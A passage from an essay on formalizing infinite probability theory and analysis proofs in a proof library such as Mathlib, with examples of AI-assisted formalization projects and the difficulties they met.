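Some of the infinite theory may be just as easy to formalize. The general envelope theorem follows from the Hahn–Banach theorem in a few steps, so it might take only a few hundred lines if Mathlib's version of Hahn–Banach fits. But it isn't obvious how much of the infinite theory a library should include. One person may want only finitely additive probabilities and the weak-* topology, while another needs countably additive distributions, Prokhorov's theorem and regret bounds over infinite histories.

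Proofs in analysis also contain difficulties that are hard to foresee. In AI4SLT, one step required justifying a passage to the limit for an entropy. The first plan mentioned a standard lemma that works only for nonnegative functions, but t log t is negative between 0 and 1. The AI needed four versions of the instructions and a trick that shifts the function to succeed. Proofs about credal sets will have similar problems wherever they combine a limit with a minimum over infinitely many distributions, as with the adversary who can wait for any number of steps.

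Ilin's hardest task was to show that certain integrals over particle velocities exist, even though the collision formula grows without limit as two particles' velocities approach each other. This took about 4,000 lines, more than a third of the final total. Early in the project, Claude Code estimated that the full formalization would take "multiple months", but it was finished within ten days.
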